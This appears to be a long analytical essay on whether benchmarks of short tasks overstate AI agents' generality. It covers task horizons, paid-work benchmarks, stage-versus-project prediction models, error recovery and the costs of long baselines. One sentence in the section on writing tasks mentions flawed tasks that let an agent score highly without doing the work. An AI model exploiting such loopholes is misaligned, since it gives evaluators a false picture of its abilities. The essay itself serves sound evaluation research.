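Adding more long tasks raised the task-horizon estimates for the strongest models, which in one respect goes against the inflation argument. An average score would probably have fallen, because models fail long tasks more often. Task horizon comes from a curve fitted to success at each length, so extra long tasks change it only if models do better or worse on them than the curve predicted. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. This supports the broader point that the estimates depend on which tasks METR chose, even though they account for length.

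The size of the shift is uncertain because the new estimates mostly fall within the old margins of error and METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had estimated before. It also changed the software it used to run the tests, though a separate comparison suggested that this had a small effect. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. It concluded that it needed to define the distribution of tasks on which it wants to measure performance.

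### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Among batteries of paid work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have the widest gap in scores. Both came out in October 2025 and compare AI work with a professional's, but the Remote Labor Index has longer tasks and far lower scores. The gap is consistent with the argument that short tasks inflate generality scores, but doesn't confirm it.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
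|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks (220 public) | 240 projects (10 public) |
| Source | Tasks that professionals wrote, based on their own work | Mostly finished freelance projects |
| Human working time | Median 4 hours, mean 8.6 | Median 11.5 hours, mean 28.9 |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, design, audio |
| What counts as success | Experts judge the AI's work as good as the professional's, or better | The same, and a reasonable client would accept it |
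| Best first result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best result in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Later result | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 21.25% (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) |

To build GDPval, OpenAI chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then the computer-based occupations that earn the most in each. It recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write the tasks. Expert graders see the request and the competing pieces of work without being told which is the AI's. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues started with projects rather than sectors. They collected 550, mostly from freelancers, and kept those that were complete and that evaluators could judge in a web viewer.

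GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Because the same model took both tests, differences between models can't explain the gap. METR's data allow a rough estimate of how much of it task length could explain. On METR's curves, the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length, and the tasks models could do at 80% reliability were about a fifth as long as those they could do at 50%. The public GDPval tasks have a median length of five hours. On a curve that steep, a model that succeeds on 84.9% of five-hour tasks would succeed on about 73% of 11.5-hour tasks.

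This estimate assumes every task has the median length, and it takes its curve from software tasks and older models. Still, the predicted drop is about 12 points and the actual one is nearly 79. For length alone to explain the full drop, each doubling in length would have to cut the odds of success about fortyfold, compared with less than twofold on METR's tasks. Within the Remote Labor Index, longer projects weren't harder.

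Most of the gap must therefore come from other differences, of which the kind of output is probably the largest. Evaluators had to be able to view the work in a browser, so the test excluded back-end programming, at which models are strong, and kept many projects that depend on seeing, hearing and using professional design software. In the first round, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The AI succeeded mostly at audio, image generation, report writing and data collection.

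GDPval may be easier than the work it represents, partly because its prompts contain all the relevant context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham also estimate that about 5% of the tasks involve predicting events that have since happened, as in an analysis of energy markets in early 2025, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

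The harness differed too. In the first Remote Labor Index runs, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software installed. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work before submission. The rise from 2.5% to Claude Fable 5's 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better conditions. Conditions alone can't explain it, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and more software than the first agents had, and it scored 3.75%, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

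Progress since then has been quick. In October 2026, Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project in 240. Artificial Analysis (2026) tests new models on its own version of GDPval, but that version can't give a comparable success rate against people because it ranks models against one another and leaves out the professionals' work.

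Neither battery shows how well a system would do on months of work inside a company, because both grade a single deliverable produced from a complete brief. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people delegate and check more work, but think they would not show that AI can do whole jobs.

### When the time allowed decides the result

A battery can also overstate a system's ability if its time limits are short. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, consists of seven difficult research-engineering tasks in machine learning. METR compared agents with human experts on these tasks under different time budgets. With two hours each, the best agents were well ahead. With eight hours, the experts narrowly overtook them, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts had a clear lead.

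If METR had allowed only two hours, it would have found agents better than experts at a kind of work that normally takes much longer, even without including any short tasks. Anyone comparing a system with people therefore needs to know how both improve with more time, as well as how long the tasks are.

METR later added the seven tasks to its task-horizon suite and set the length of each at eight hours. An agent passed if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. In early 2025 the best models still usually failed, since o3's task horizon was 110 minutes.

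Agents have since moved well past that point in programming. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE, whose tasks take humans more than twice as long, and Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 98% on the hard version of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a later edition of the software benchmark. The 2024 crossover at eight hours therefore doesn't indicate what current models can do. But a high success rate on 20-hour tasks still doesn't measure the other half of the RE-Bench comparison, how much further an expert would get with another 20 hours.

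### Reweighting, length bands and minimum requirements

Testers have three main ways to stop short tasks from dominating a score. They can reweight the tasks to match the target work, report a separate score for each length band, or require a minimum success rate on long projects before they call a system general. The choice affects how System A, from the example, compares with System B, a second invented system that succeeds on 60% of tasks at every length.

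| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success by band, shortest to longest | 95%, 75%, 30% | 60%, 60%, 60% |
| Average by task | 87% | 60% |
| Average weighted by hours in the target work | 56.5% | 60% |
| At least 50% required on multi-day projects | Fails | Passes |

Reweighting keeps a single number, which makes systems easy to compare, and here it reverses their order. Mazeika and colleagues report a similar measure, the dollar value of the projects each agent completed. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, which made up 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). Every other agent's share by value was also lower than its share by count. These figures rest on at most half a dozen successes, so the exact ratio means little.

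Reweighting can make a score depend heavily on a small sample of tasks. In the worked example, five tasks determine half of the reweighted score, so one lucky success on a multi-day project adds ten points, compared with one point in the plain average. Reweighting also requires knowing how real work is distributed across task lengths, and nobody has that data. A reader who sees only "56.5%" can't see which weights were chosen, or tell whether the system is mediocre at everything or excellent at short tasks and poor at long ones.

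Separate scores for each band avoid both problems. Readers can apply their own weights to the 95%, 75% and 30%, so nobody has to agree on the distribution first. The bands can also show when success doesn't depend on task length. The Center for AI Safety found the flat pattern in the Remote Labor Index when it grouped projects by length, and decided to keep reporting the overall rate instead of a task horizon.

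The top band is the weak point because "several days" could mean five two-day tasks or five three-month ones, and a reader interested in month-long work would draw opposite conclusions from the two sets. Reports should give the number of tasks in each band, their median length and the length of the longest.

A minimum requirement suits claims of generality better than an average does, because under Morris and colleagues' rule, failing a whole class of ordinary work defeats such a claim. To make long projects compulsory, people need to agree only that such work is common and important, which is much easier than agreeing on its share of all hours. A developer then couldn't make up for failure on long projects by improving on exam questions from 95% to 99%.

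The threshold is hard to choose because skilled people also fail long tasks. Of the 558 attempts that METR's human testers made on its longer software tasks and RE-Bench, 286 (51%) succeeded. A threshold of 90% could therefore exclude most professionals, at least under test conditions. It would be fairer to set the threshold relative to what skilled people achieve on the same projects with the same time and information. The test also needs enough projects to estimate a system's success rate reliably. With only five, a system whose true success rate is 30% would still pass at least three about one time in six.

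Evaluators should report band scores as standard, since the other two remedies can be calculated from band scores, but band scores can't be calculated from them. Evaluators can then require a minimum score on long projects before calling a system "general". Reweighting is most useful for a narrower question, such as how much of one company's work a system could take over, because a company can find out how its own hours divide between short jobs and long projects.

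## What success on separate stages predicts about the whole project

If a test sets a minimum score on long projects, someone has to run those projects, which takes a lot of time and money. It would be cheaper to cut each project into stages, test an agent on each stage separately and use the results to calculate how often it would complete the whole project. How well this works depends mostly on what happens after the agent makes a mistake. A mistake may do no harm if the agent finds and repairs it, but it can damage all the later work if it goes unnoticed.

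### The product rule

Suppose a project has four stages and an agent passes each of them 80% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, about 80 get through the first stage, 64 through the second, 51 through the third and 41 through the fourth. The chance of completing the project is the product of the four success rates, 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The same calculation works when the rates differ, so an agent with success rates of 90% and 80% on two stages has a 72% chance of passing both.

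The rule is exact if each rate is the agent's chance of passing a stage after it has passed all the earlier ones. Testers who measure those rates separately start the agent from a correct version of the earlier work and assume that it would do equally well starting from its own. They also assume that a failed stage ends the project, so the agent never goes back to repair it.

If all stages are equally hard and an agent completes each with probability *p*, the number of stages it can complete with probability *s* is ln *s* / ln *p*. Its chance of finishing drops below one half at 69 stages if *p* is 99%, and at 693 stages if *p* is 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can make progress look slower than it is, because a small gain per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. For the same reason,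 a small error in the measured rate per stage can greatly change the prediction for a whole project. An agent would finish a 200-stage project 13% of the time at 99% per stage and 82% of the time at 99.9%, and a few hundred short tasks are barely enough to distinguish those two rates.

Multiplying averages causes a different error. Suppose an agent attempts a set of four-stage projects and passes every stage in the easy half but only 60% of stages in the hard half. Its average pass rate is 80%, and multiplying that rate over four stages gives a predicted completion rate of 41%. But the agent finishes all of the easy projects and 13% of the hard ones, or 56% overall. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying the pass rates within each project before averaging across projects.

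### Ord's half-life model

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same reasoning to minutes instead of stages. In this model, an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its risk of failure is the same for every minute a person would need for the task. Its chance of success is then 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *t* is the human working time and *h* is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% task horizon. An agent with a half-life of four hours succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and 12.5% of twelve-hour tasks. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work.

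The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed more reliably. Setting 0.5^(*t*/*h*) equal to 0.8 gives *t*/*h* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, or roughly three and a half minutes for the agent with a four-hour half-life.

METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data. The curves fitted in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) imply ratios of about 0.27 for o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5, also slightly below 0.32.

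A ratio below 0.32 means that success falls more gradually with task length than the half-life predicts. The agent does worse than predicted on tasks shorter than its 50% horizon and better on longer ones. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard after seeing fits of a more flexible curve, in which the risk of failure can rise or fall during a task. In those fits, the risk fell during a task for every model, and it fell faster for people than for models.

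The choice of curve makes a large difference for long projects. For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, a constant half-life predicts a 0.1% chance of completing a 40-hour project. The flexible curve, with the shape Ord reports as typical of AI agents, predicts about 6%. METR's type of curve predicts about 9% if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. All three predict 50% for four-hour tasks, so data from tasks of about that length can't show which is accurate at 40 hours.

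The apparent fall in risk may also come from averaging over different tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks in a battery and four hours on the other half. Its risk is constant within every task, but its combined 50% horizon is about 72 minutes and its 80% horizon about 18.5 minutes, a ratio of 0.26. Risk seems to fall because the longer tasks the agent completes are mostly of the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proves that curves of METR's type with a ratio of one quarter or less can always arise this way.

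Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes during the task. If the risk is constant, passing a task on two runs out of two should be as likely as passing a similar task twice as long on a single run. Using METR's published runs, Zhao found no evidence that risk falls within tasks. For the five strongest models in METR's first suite, the data suggested that it rises, because they passed both runs more often than a constant or falling risk allows. In the second suite, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

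Even the first result has two possible explanations. The risk of failure might rise during a task as errors build up, or longer tasks might be harder in ways that human working time doesn't capture. METR's data can't distinguish between them because nobody tested the same task at several lengths. A mismatch with 0.32 therefore shows that the simplest model doesn't fit a collection of tasks, but it is weak evidence about whether an agent becomes less reliable during one project.

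### The horizon residual

The direct way to test whether success on separate stages predicts success on the whole project is to run an agent on both. Peng and colleagues propose summarising the comparison with the horizon residual, the natural logarithm of the ratio of predicted to observed success rates. If an 80% success rate on each of four stages predicts 41% for the whole project, and the agent completes it 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. The agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual of zero means the prediction was right, and a negative one means the agent did better on the whole project than predicted.

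When testers measure the shortfall as a logarithm, the contributions from each stage add up to the total. In this example, the four stages might contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The third stage then contributes the most, although the cause may be an earlier error that did no visible damage until then.

Success on a project can fall with length for three reasons, and the residual separates one of them from the other two:

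| Reason for the decline | Success on each stage, tested separately | Success on the whole | Horizon residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chances to fail | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 41% | 0 |
| Harder stages | 80%, 80%, 60%, 40% | 15% | 0 |
| Harm from the agent's own earlier work | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 10% | 1.41 |

This only works if testers measure the project's actual stages. A tester who took the 80% from an ordinary set of short tasks would predict 41% for the project with harder stages but observe 15%. The residual would be 0.98 even though the agent's earlier work did no harm.

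The starting point for each stage also affects the result. If a tester begins the second stage of a repair by showing the agent where the bug is, the agent no longer has to find it. Testers may also allow more total time and more retries across the separate stages than in the full project. Either difference can produce a positive residual, so Peng and colleagues want testers to publish these choices as well as the division into stages.

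### Agents that build on their own code

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare the same software tasks with and without a correct starting point. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the development of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality, with 109 dependencies between them. In the separate test, the agent starts each milestone from the code the real developers had at that point. In the continuous test, it starts from the original code and keeps all its changes, and each new milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the ones it depends on.

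The models scored around 80% or more on separate milestones, but the best score in continuous work was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% on separate milestones to 21.1% in continuous work.

Most of this drop must come from what the agent carries forward, which is its own code and the record of a long session. The milestones are identical in both tests, and the score is an average over milestones rather than the chance of completing all of them, so more chances to fail can't explain the drop.

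The score gives partial credit, combining the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass with a measure of how many working tests it breaks. Agents added features at a fairly steady rate throughout the projects, but they increasingly failed to keep existing software working. An average milestone has about 17 tests for new functions and more than 6,200 for old ones, and a single early mistake can make tests fail at dozens of later milestones. The drop to 38% may therefore reflect fewer separate mistakes than it seems to. Gemini 3 Pro had the best result on a stricter measure, passing every test in 13.37% of milestones, most of them early in the projects.

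*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) used shorter sequences. The benchmark has 100 chains of three to five real bugs, 304 in total, from 54 Python projects. The fixes within a chain touch overlapping code. To keep the individual bugs manageable, Jin and colleagues included only chains in which a model could solve more than half of the bugs from a correct starting state.

Seven models were each tested with three ways of managing context. The models fixed 58.9% of bugs on average when the code contained correct fixes for all the earlier bugs, and 36.5% when it contained their own earlier changes instead. Also keeping the conversation from the earlier bugs made almost no difference, at 36.9%.

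Later bugs were not harder in themselves. When GPT-5.5 started each bug from a correct state, its success rate rose from 61% on the first bug in a chain to 76% on the third, but in continuous work it fell from 63% to 28%. Of the 663 later bugs that models failed to fix in continuous work with their full history, the same model could fix 318 (48%) from a correct starting state.

The results for whole chains are different. From correct starting states, the models fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains, almost exactly what the product rule gives for three bugs with a 58.9% success rate each. In continuous work, they still fixed every bug in 17.0% of chains, so the horizon residual is ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16. Multiplying each model's rates at the three positions raises the prediction to about 23% and the residual to about 0.3, still far below the 1.41 in the invented example.

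This is probably because an agent's earlier work makes later bugs harder mainly when it contains a mistake. An agent that fixes the first bug properly starts the second from code much like the correct version. A wrong fix makes the second bug harder, but the chain has already failed by then. Mistakes therefore cluster in the same chains. Cubing the 36.5% success rate from continuous work would predict complete success in only 5% of chains, less than a third of the true figure.

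Harm from earlier work thus affects how much of a project gets done much more than it affects the chance of a flawless result, at least in chains this short. The exception is a fix that passes its own tests but leaves out something that a later stage needs. In one chain, the original developers had changed five files to fix a bug, while the agent changed only the two that the bug report mentioned. A later test then failed even though the agent had fixed the later bug correctly. Among the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to one shared file, omissions outnumbered excessive changes by about nine to one.

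The agent is hardly to blame for some of these omissions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that later tests sometimes depend on requirements that nobody could have inferred from the earlier bug reports. A different but reasonable solution to one stage can be incompatible with the next stage as the benchmark defines it. On a real project, whoever wrote the next request would probably take account of the existing code.

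### Errors in the record of a long task

The text of a conversation can also hurt a model's performance. Sinha and colleagues gave models a deliberately easy task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of common words, each paired with a number, and at every turn it had to add the number for one more word to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

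Models did worse when Sinha and colleagues planted more wrong answers in the history. Even with a fully correct history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone also had some effect. Very large models handled 100 turns of correct history almost perfectly, but still did worse when the history contained wrong answers.

By contrast, the versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Since today's leading models all reason in this way, this effect may matter less than it did in 2025. The ChainSWE results fit that interpretation, because carrying over the conversation changed little while carrying over the code changed a lot. A model can ignore a wrong answer in a conversation and work out the next step from scratch, but it has to repair faulty code or build on it.

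Longer tasks also produce kinds of failure that a test of one stage rarely shows. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and used a language model to label what went wrong. As tasks got longer, poor plans and forgotten instructions made up a larger share of the failures. In one database example, the agent deleted a backup before it had finished transferring the data. The deletion was a mistake only because it came too early. The labels don't prove what caused the failures, and Wang and colleagues checked them against human judgement on only 40 runs.

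### When agents repair their mistakes

The product rule multiplies the success rates of the stages, which assumes that a failed stage ends the project. For an agent with an 80% chance of passing each of four stages, the rule predicts a 41% chance of completing the project. If a reliable check detects each failure and allows one more attempt, also with an 80% chance of success, the agent passes each stage 96% of the time and completes the project 85% of the time, about twice as often as the rule predicts.

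The translation of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, with its approximately 29,500 intermediate theorems, is an extreme example. If an agent had a 99.9% chance of proving each one and could not retry, the product rule would give it less than one chance in a trillion of proving them all. The translation succeeded because Lean rejected faulty proofs and the agents could try again.

In most work, a second attempt helps less than this calculation suggests, because an agent that fails once often fails again for the same reason. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that a model's repeated runs on a METR task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

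Still, agents do recover from many errors on their own. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents resolved 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. The share ranged from 33% for GPT-5 on web tasks to 66% for the best of three models on desktop tasks. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from all their errors and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Part of this difference probably arises because easier tasks make both recovery and completion more likely.

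*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) classified successful runs on 36 command-line tasks. In 39% to 44% of these runs, depending on how the model had been trained, the agent made an error, then diagnosed and repaired it. A prediction method that treated the first error as fatal would have wrongly classed those runs as failures.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), however, reports that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often than on short tasks.

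These findings are compatible if recovery depends on whether something alerts the agent to its error. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of survival in a simulated world, provides some support for this. Every agent that ran out of food eventually found and ate some, and nearly all recovered from rejected commands. But when no error message prompted them, agents lost track of details and left out the last steps of longer jobs. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude from the literature that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside feedback.

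The product rule can therefore err in either direction, depending on the project. It tends to be too pessimistic about software with thorough tests, because failures are visible and the agent can retry. If a market analysis rests on a misread table, the rule tends to be too optimistic, because each later section can look fine while repeating the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model in which an agent's survival over a long run depends mainly on how often it detects an error and recovers.

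Earlier work can also help an agent directly. In the middle part of SWE-Milestone's continuous runs, agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns than on the same milestones tested separately, since they already knew the code. They lost this advantage later, as they spent more effort on accumulated errors.

### What stage tests can replace

Stage tests are good at identifying projects that an agent is unlikely to finish. If an agent passes each of five necessary stages only 30% of the time from a correct starting point, and can't detect and retry failures, its chance of finishing is about 0.2%, so there's little reason to pay for many full runs. Stage tests also show which part of a project is holding an agent back, and they can show progress while the agent still almost never finishes the whole project.

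Tests of separate stages can't measure the work the tester has already done in dividing up the project, such as choosing and ordering the stages. They also can't show whether an agent will remember an instruction from the first day, notice a silent error in its own work or leave behind something it can build on a week later. An agent could pass every stage test and still be poor at all of these, so a claim of generality that covers long projects needs some runs of complete projects.

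A sensible compromise is to test many stages separately and run a smaller number of complete projects to estimate the horizon residual. Testers could then use the residual to correct predictions for similar projects, but they would have to measure it again for each new model or harness. None of the studies that Peng and colleagues reviewed in July 2026 carried out the full comparison they propose, so testers have no established typical value to use.

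The number of complete runs can't be very small either. In the example with a predicted 41% and an observed 10%, if the tester made 20 attempts at each stage and 20 at the whole project, Peng and colleagues' approximate formula gives a 95% range of about 0 to 2.8 for the residual of 1.41. Increasing the attempts at each stage to 200 barely narrows that range, while increasing the attempts at the whole project to 100 instead narrows it to about 0.7 to 2.1.

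## What it costs to build and run long tasks

Testers need dozens of complete runs to estimate how well an agent does on whole projects. They must pay to write each task and its software environment, check that a person can solve it, time people on it, run the agents, and replace tasks that leak into training data. Most of these costs grow with the length of the task, since testers must pay each person who solves a 40-hour task for about 40 hours of work.

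The best-documented example is HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in METR's first task-horizon suite. HCAST tasks take people from one minute to 30 hours.

### Writing and checking a task

An HCAST task consists of written instructions, starting materials such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. METR commissioned some of the tasks from outsiders, one of whom wrote *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. In a reply to that post, an author of METR's paper says that writing good tasks from scratch is very expensive, so the team made about as few as it could while keeping the margins of error acceptable. The reply gives no price per task. For comparison, GPQA, a set of exam questions, cost on the order of $100,000, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026),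 a personal post by a METR employee.

Someone then has to solve the task, because an agent's failure shows little about its ability if the task is impossible. METR had a person complete each of its tasks at least once. Many of these people were METR staff or worked under looser conditions than the official timed attempts, so METR left their times out of its baseline figures. A tester can therefore pay for a 30-hour solution that doesn't count as a baseline.

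These checks missed a good many faults. METR removed or redefined about a third of the first suite's tasks in its January 2026 revision. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says the usual reasons were confusing descriptions, errors in the scoring program, or ways for an agent to get a high score without doing the work. Such faults probably take more work to find in long tasks, since a fault in the last stage of a 40-hour project may show up only when somebody reaches that stage.

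### Paying people for baselines

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used more than 800 human baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. METR's staff did 249 of them on tasks of 30 seconds or less, which took a few hours at most. The other 558, on HCAST and RE-Bench, therefore averaged about four and a half hours each, and 286 succeeded.

METR spent over $150,000 on baselines, according to the author who replied to the contributor's post. That comes to at least $59 per hour of human work and about $520 per successful attempt, excluding payments to task writers and the cost of the software for running the sessions. METR recorded people's screens and audio and reviewed the recordings to catch cheating. It also paid bonuses for completing a task and for beating other people's times.

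METR had to estimate how long people would take on 21 HCAST tasks in its first suite, partly from similar tasks that people did complete. Estimates matter more as tasks get longer. Among tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on 6 of 14 in the first suite but only 5 of 31 in the second.

The contributor's own task shows how unreliable a time estimate can be. No baseliner completed it, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor vouches for the tester's honesty but distrusts the arrangement. METR's data also list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

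A larger budget may not solve this, because many programmers no longer want to do long tasks without AI. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, a LessWrong post, reports that it is generally hard to persuade people to do long software tasks this way. METR had a similar problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that some developers declined to take part, or kept some of their work out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work faster.

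*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* suggests letting people use AI as they normally would and recording the combined cost of their hours and the AI's computing. These costs would be easier to collect and could include work by several people. But AI computing gets cheaper over time, so a task that cost $5,000 this year might cost $2,000 next year without becoming any shorter for an unaided person. The post proposes keeping separate sets of tasks for different dates. That could work for tracking costs, but it wouldn't measure how long the tasks take an unaided person.

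### Why long baselines are too short

Human baseline times for long tasks also tend to be too low, because people give up and METR averages only the times from successful attempts. According to the contributor, METR mostly stopped attempts at about eight hours.

Suppose five people would need 4, 6, 8, 20 and 40 hours to finish a task, a geometric mean of about 10.9 hours. If the tester stops everyone at eight hours, only the first three finish, and the geometric mean of their times is 5.8 hours. The tester has paid for 34 hours of work and recorded about half the task's true length. The error grows with the length of the task. Under an eight-hour limit, a task that takes people between 1 and 100 hours would get about the same recorded length as one that takes them between 1 and 10.

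Because of how METR paid its human testers, they could earn more by guessing quickly or by leaving a hard task for one they expected to finish. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, but when it calculated their task horizon the way it does for models, the result was only about an hour and a half, which METR considers artificially low.

There are still good reasons to leave out failed human attempts. Some people failed because they lacked the right expertise, got bored or were interrupted, which reveals little about how hard the task is for a model. To use the failures properly, METR would have to estimate how the chance of success rises with time spent on each task, and that would take many more attempts. METR accepts that its estimates of task length are probably too low for long tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon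 trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates that counting failed human attempts would raise models' task horizons by 28% to 47%.

Estimated times may also be too high, as when a tester earns more by reporting more hours. A suite that times people on its medium tasks but estimates the times for its longest ones can therefore exaggerate how much longer the longest tasks take.

### Running the agents

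Researchers need to time people on a task only once, but they have to run agents on it again for every new model. METR runs each model six times on each task. Computing for short tasks is cheap. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* notes that many software benchmarks spend only about $1 to $10 on an agent's attempt, even when the task would take a person weeks. Limiting spending this way may save money but give a misleading result, because the score does not distinguish an agent that ran out of budget from one that could not do the work.

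In MirrorCode, a benchmark of whole programs, the agent worked for 19 days on a single run of one of the largest tasks, which cost $2,600. At that price, six runs of one model on that task would cost $15,600.

Repeating runs is also a poor substitute for having more tasks. In an example from METR, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, six runs per task would reduce the random error in its overall success rate by 15% compared with one run, and unlimited runs would reduce it by only 18%. Most of the error comes from which tasks happen to be in the test, and only more tasks can reduce that part.

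### Replacing tasks that leak

If a task or its solution gets into a model's training data, the model may recall the answer instead of working it out. This is called contamination. It is especially wasteful for long tasks, because the tester loses the many hours spent writing, solving and timing the task.

METR keeps most HCAST tasks private and grades each by how exposed it is. From safest to least safe, the grades cover tasks that only METR has seen and used, tasks whose problem is online but whose solution isn't, tasks with both online, and tasks with a public solution that looks easy to memorise. A contributor points out that METR has to trust its task writers, because it has no sure way to find out whether they have used the same idea elsewhere.

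Using only the safest tasks leaves few to test with. When the contributor repeated METR's analysis on just the HCAST tasks in the top grade, 32 of the suite's 170 tasks remained. METR's author replied that having fewer tasks would by itself make the margins of error about 2.3 times as wide.

A company can also license private work. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built from the unpublished code of real companies. Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and harness, running each one eight times on each of the ten tasks, for a total of 640 runs. The best combination, with Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its runs. With only ten tasks, the standard error of that score (the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one) could be as large as 15 points, despite the repeated runs.

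Tasks also have to be replaced once models can solve nearly all of them. METR's progress report for December 2025 to February 2026 described the suite released in January as nearly saturated. Projects that take months to write and time may therefore be too easy once they are ready.

### A worked example

The number of tasks a tester needs depends on how precisely the success rate has to be measured. If an agent's true success rate is *p* and the test has *n* independent tasks, the standard error of the measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a true rate of 30%, a standard error of 5 percentage points requires 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² = 84 tasks. Even with that many tasks, the measured rate would usually fall anywhere between 20% and 40%.

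Suppose a test has 84 tasks, each task takes a skilled person 40 hours, and the tester pays $100 an hour for three baselines per task. The baselines would cost 84 × 3 × 40 × $100, or about $1 million. If each task took a month, or 160 hours, they would cost about $4 million.

The table adds the other costs, and all its prices are invented. It assumes that writing a task takes as long as solving it, that one extra person solves each task as a check, that a run costs $250 on a 40-hour task and $1,000 on a 160-hour one, and that a quarter of the tasks need replacing each year.

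| | 84 tasks of 40 hours | 84 tasks of 160 hours | 5 tasks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $336,000 | $1,344,000 | $20,000 |
| One checking solution per task | $336,000 | $1,344,000 | $20,000 |
| Three baselines per task | $1,008,000 | $4,032,000 | $60,000 |
| Six runs per task, one model | $126,000 | $504,000 | $7,500 |
| Replacements per year | $420,000 | $1,680,000 | $25,000 |
| Standard error at 30% success | 5 points | 5 points | 20 points |

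The five-task test is cheap but gives a very imprecise estimate of an agent's success rate. An agent with a true success rate of 30% would fail all five tasks about one time in six. Precision gets expensive quickly, since halving the standard error from 5 points to 2.5 means running 336 tasks instead of 84.

These baseline costs are probably too low because they assume that every attempt succeeds, whereas about half of METR's did. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, the METR employee estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. That is about $310 an hour, roughly five times what METR seems to have paid for its earlier baselines. At that rate, the example's three baselines for each of 84 tasks would cost about $3.2 million.

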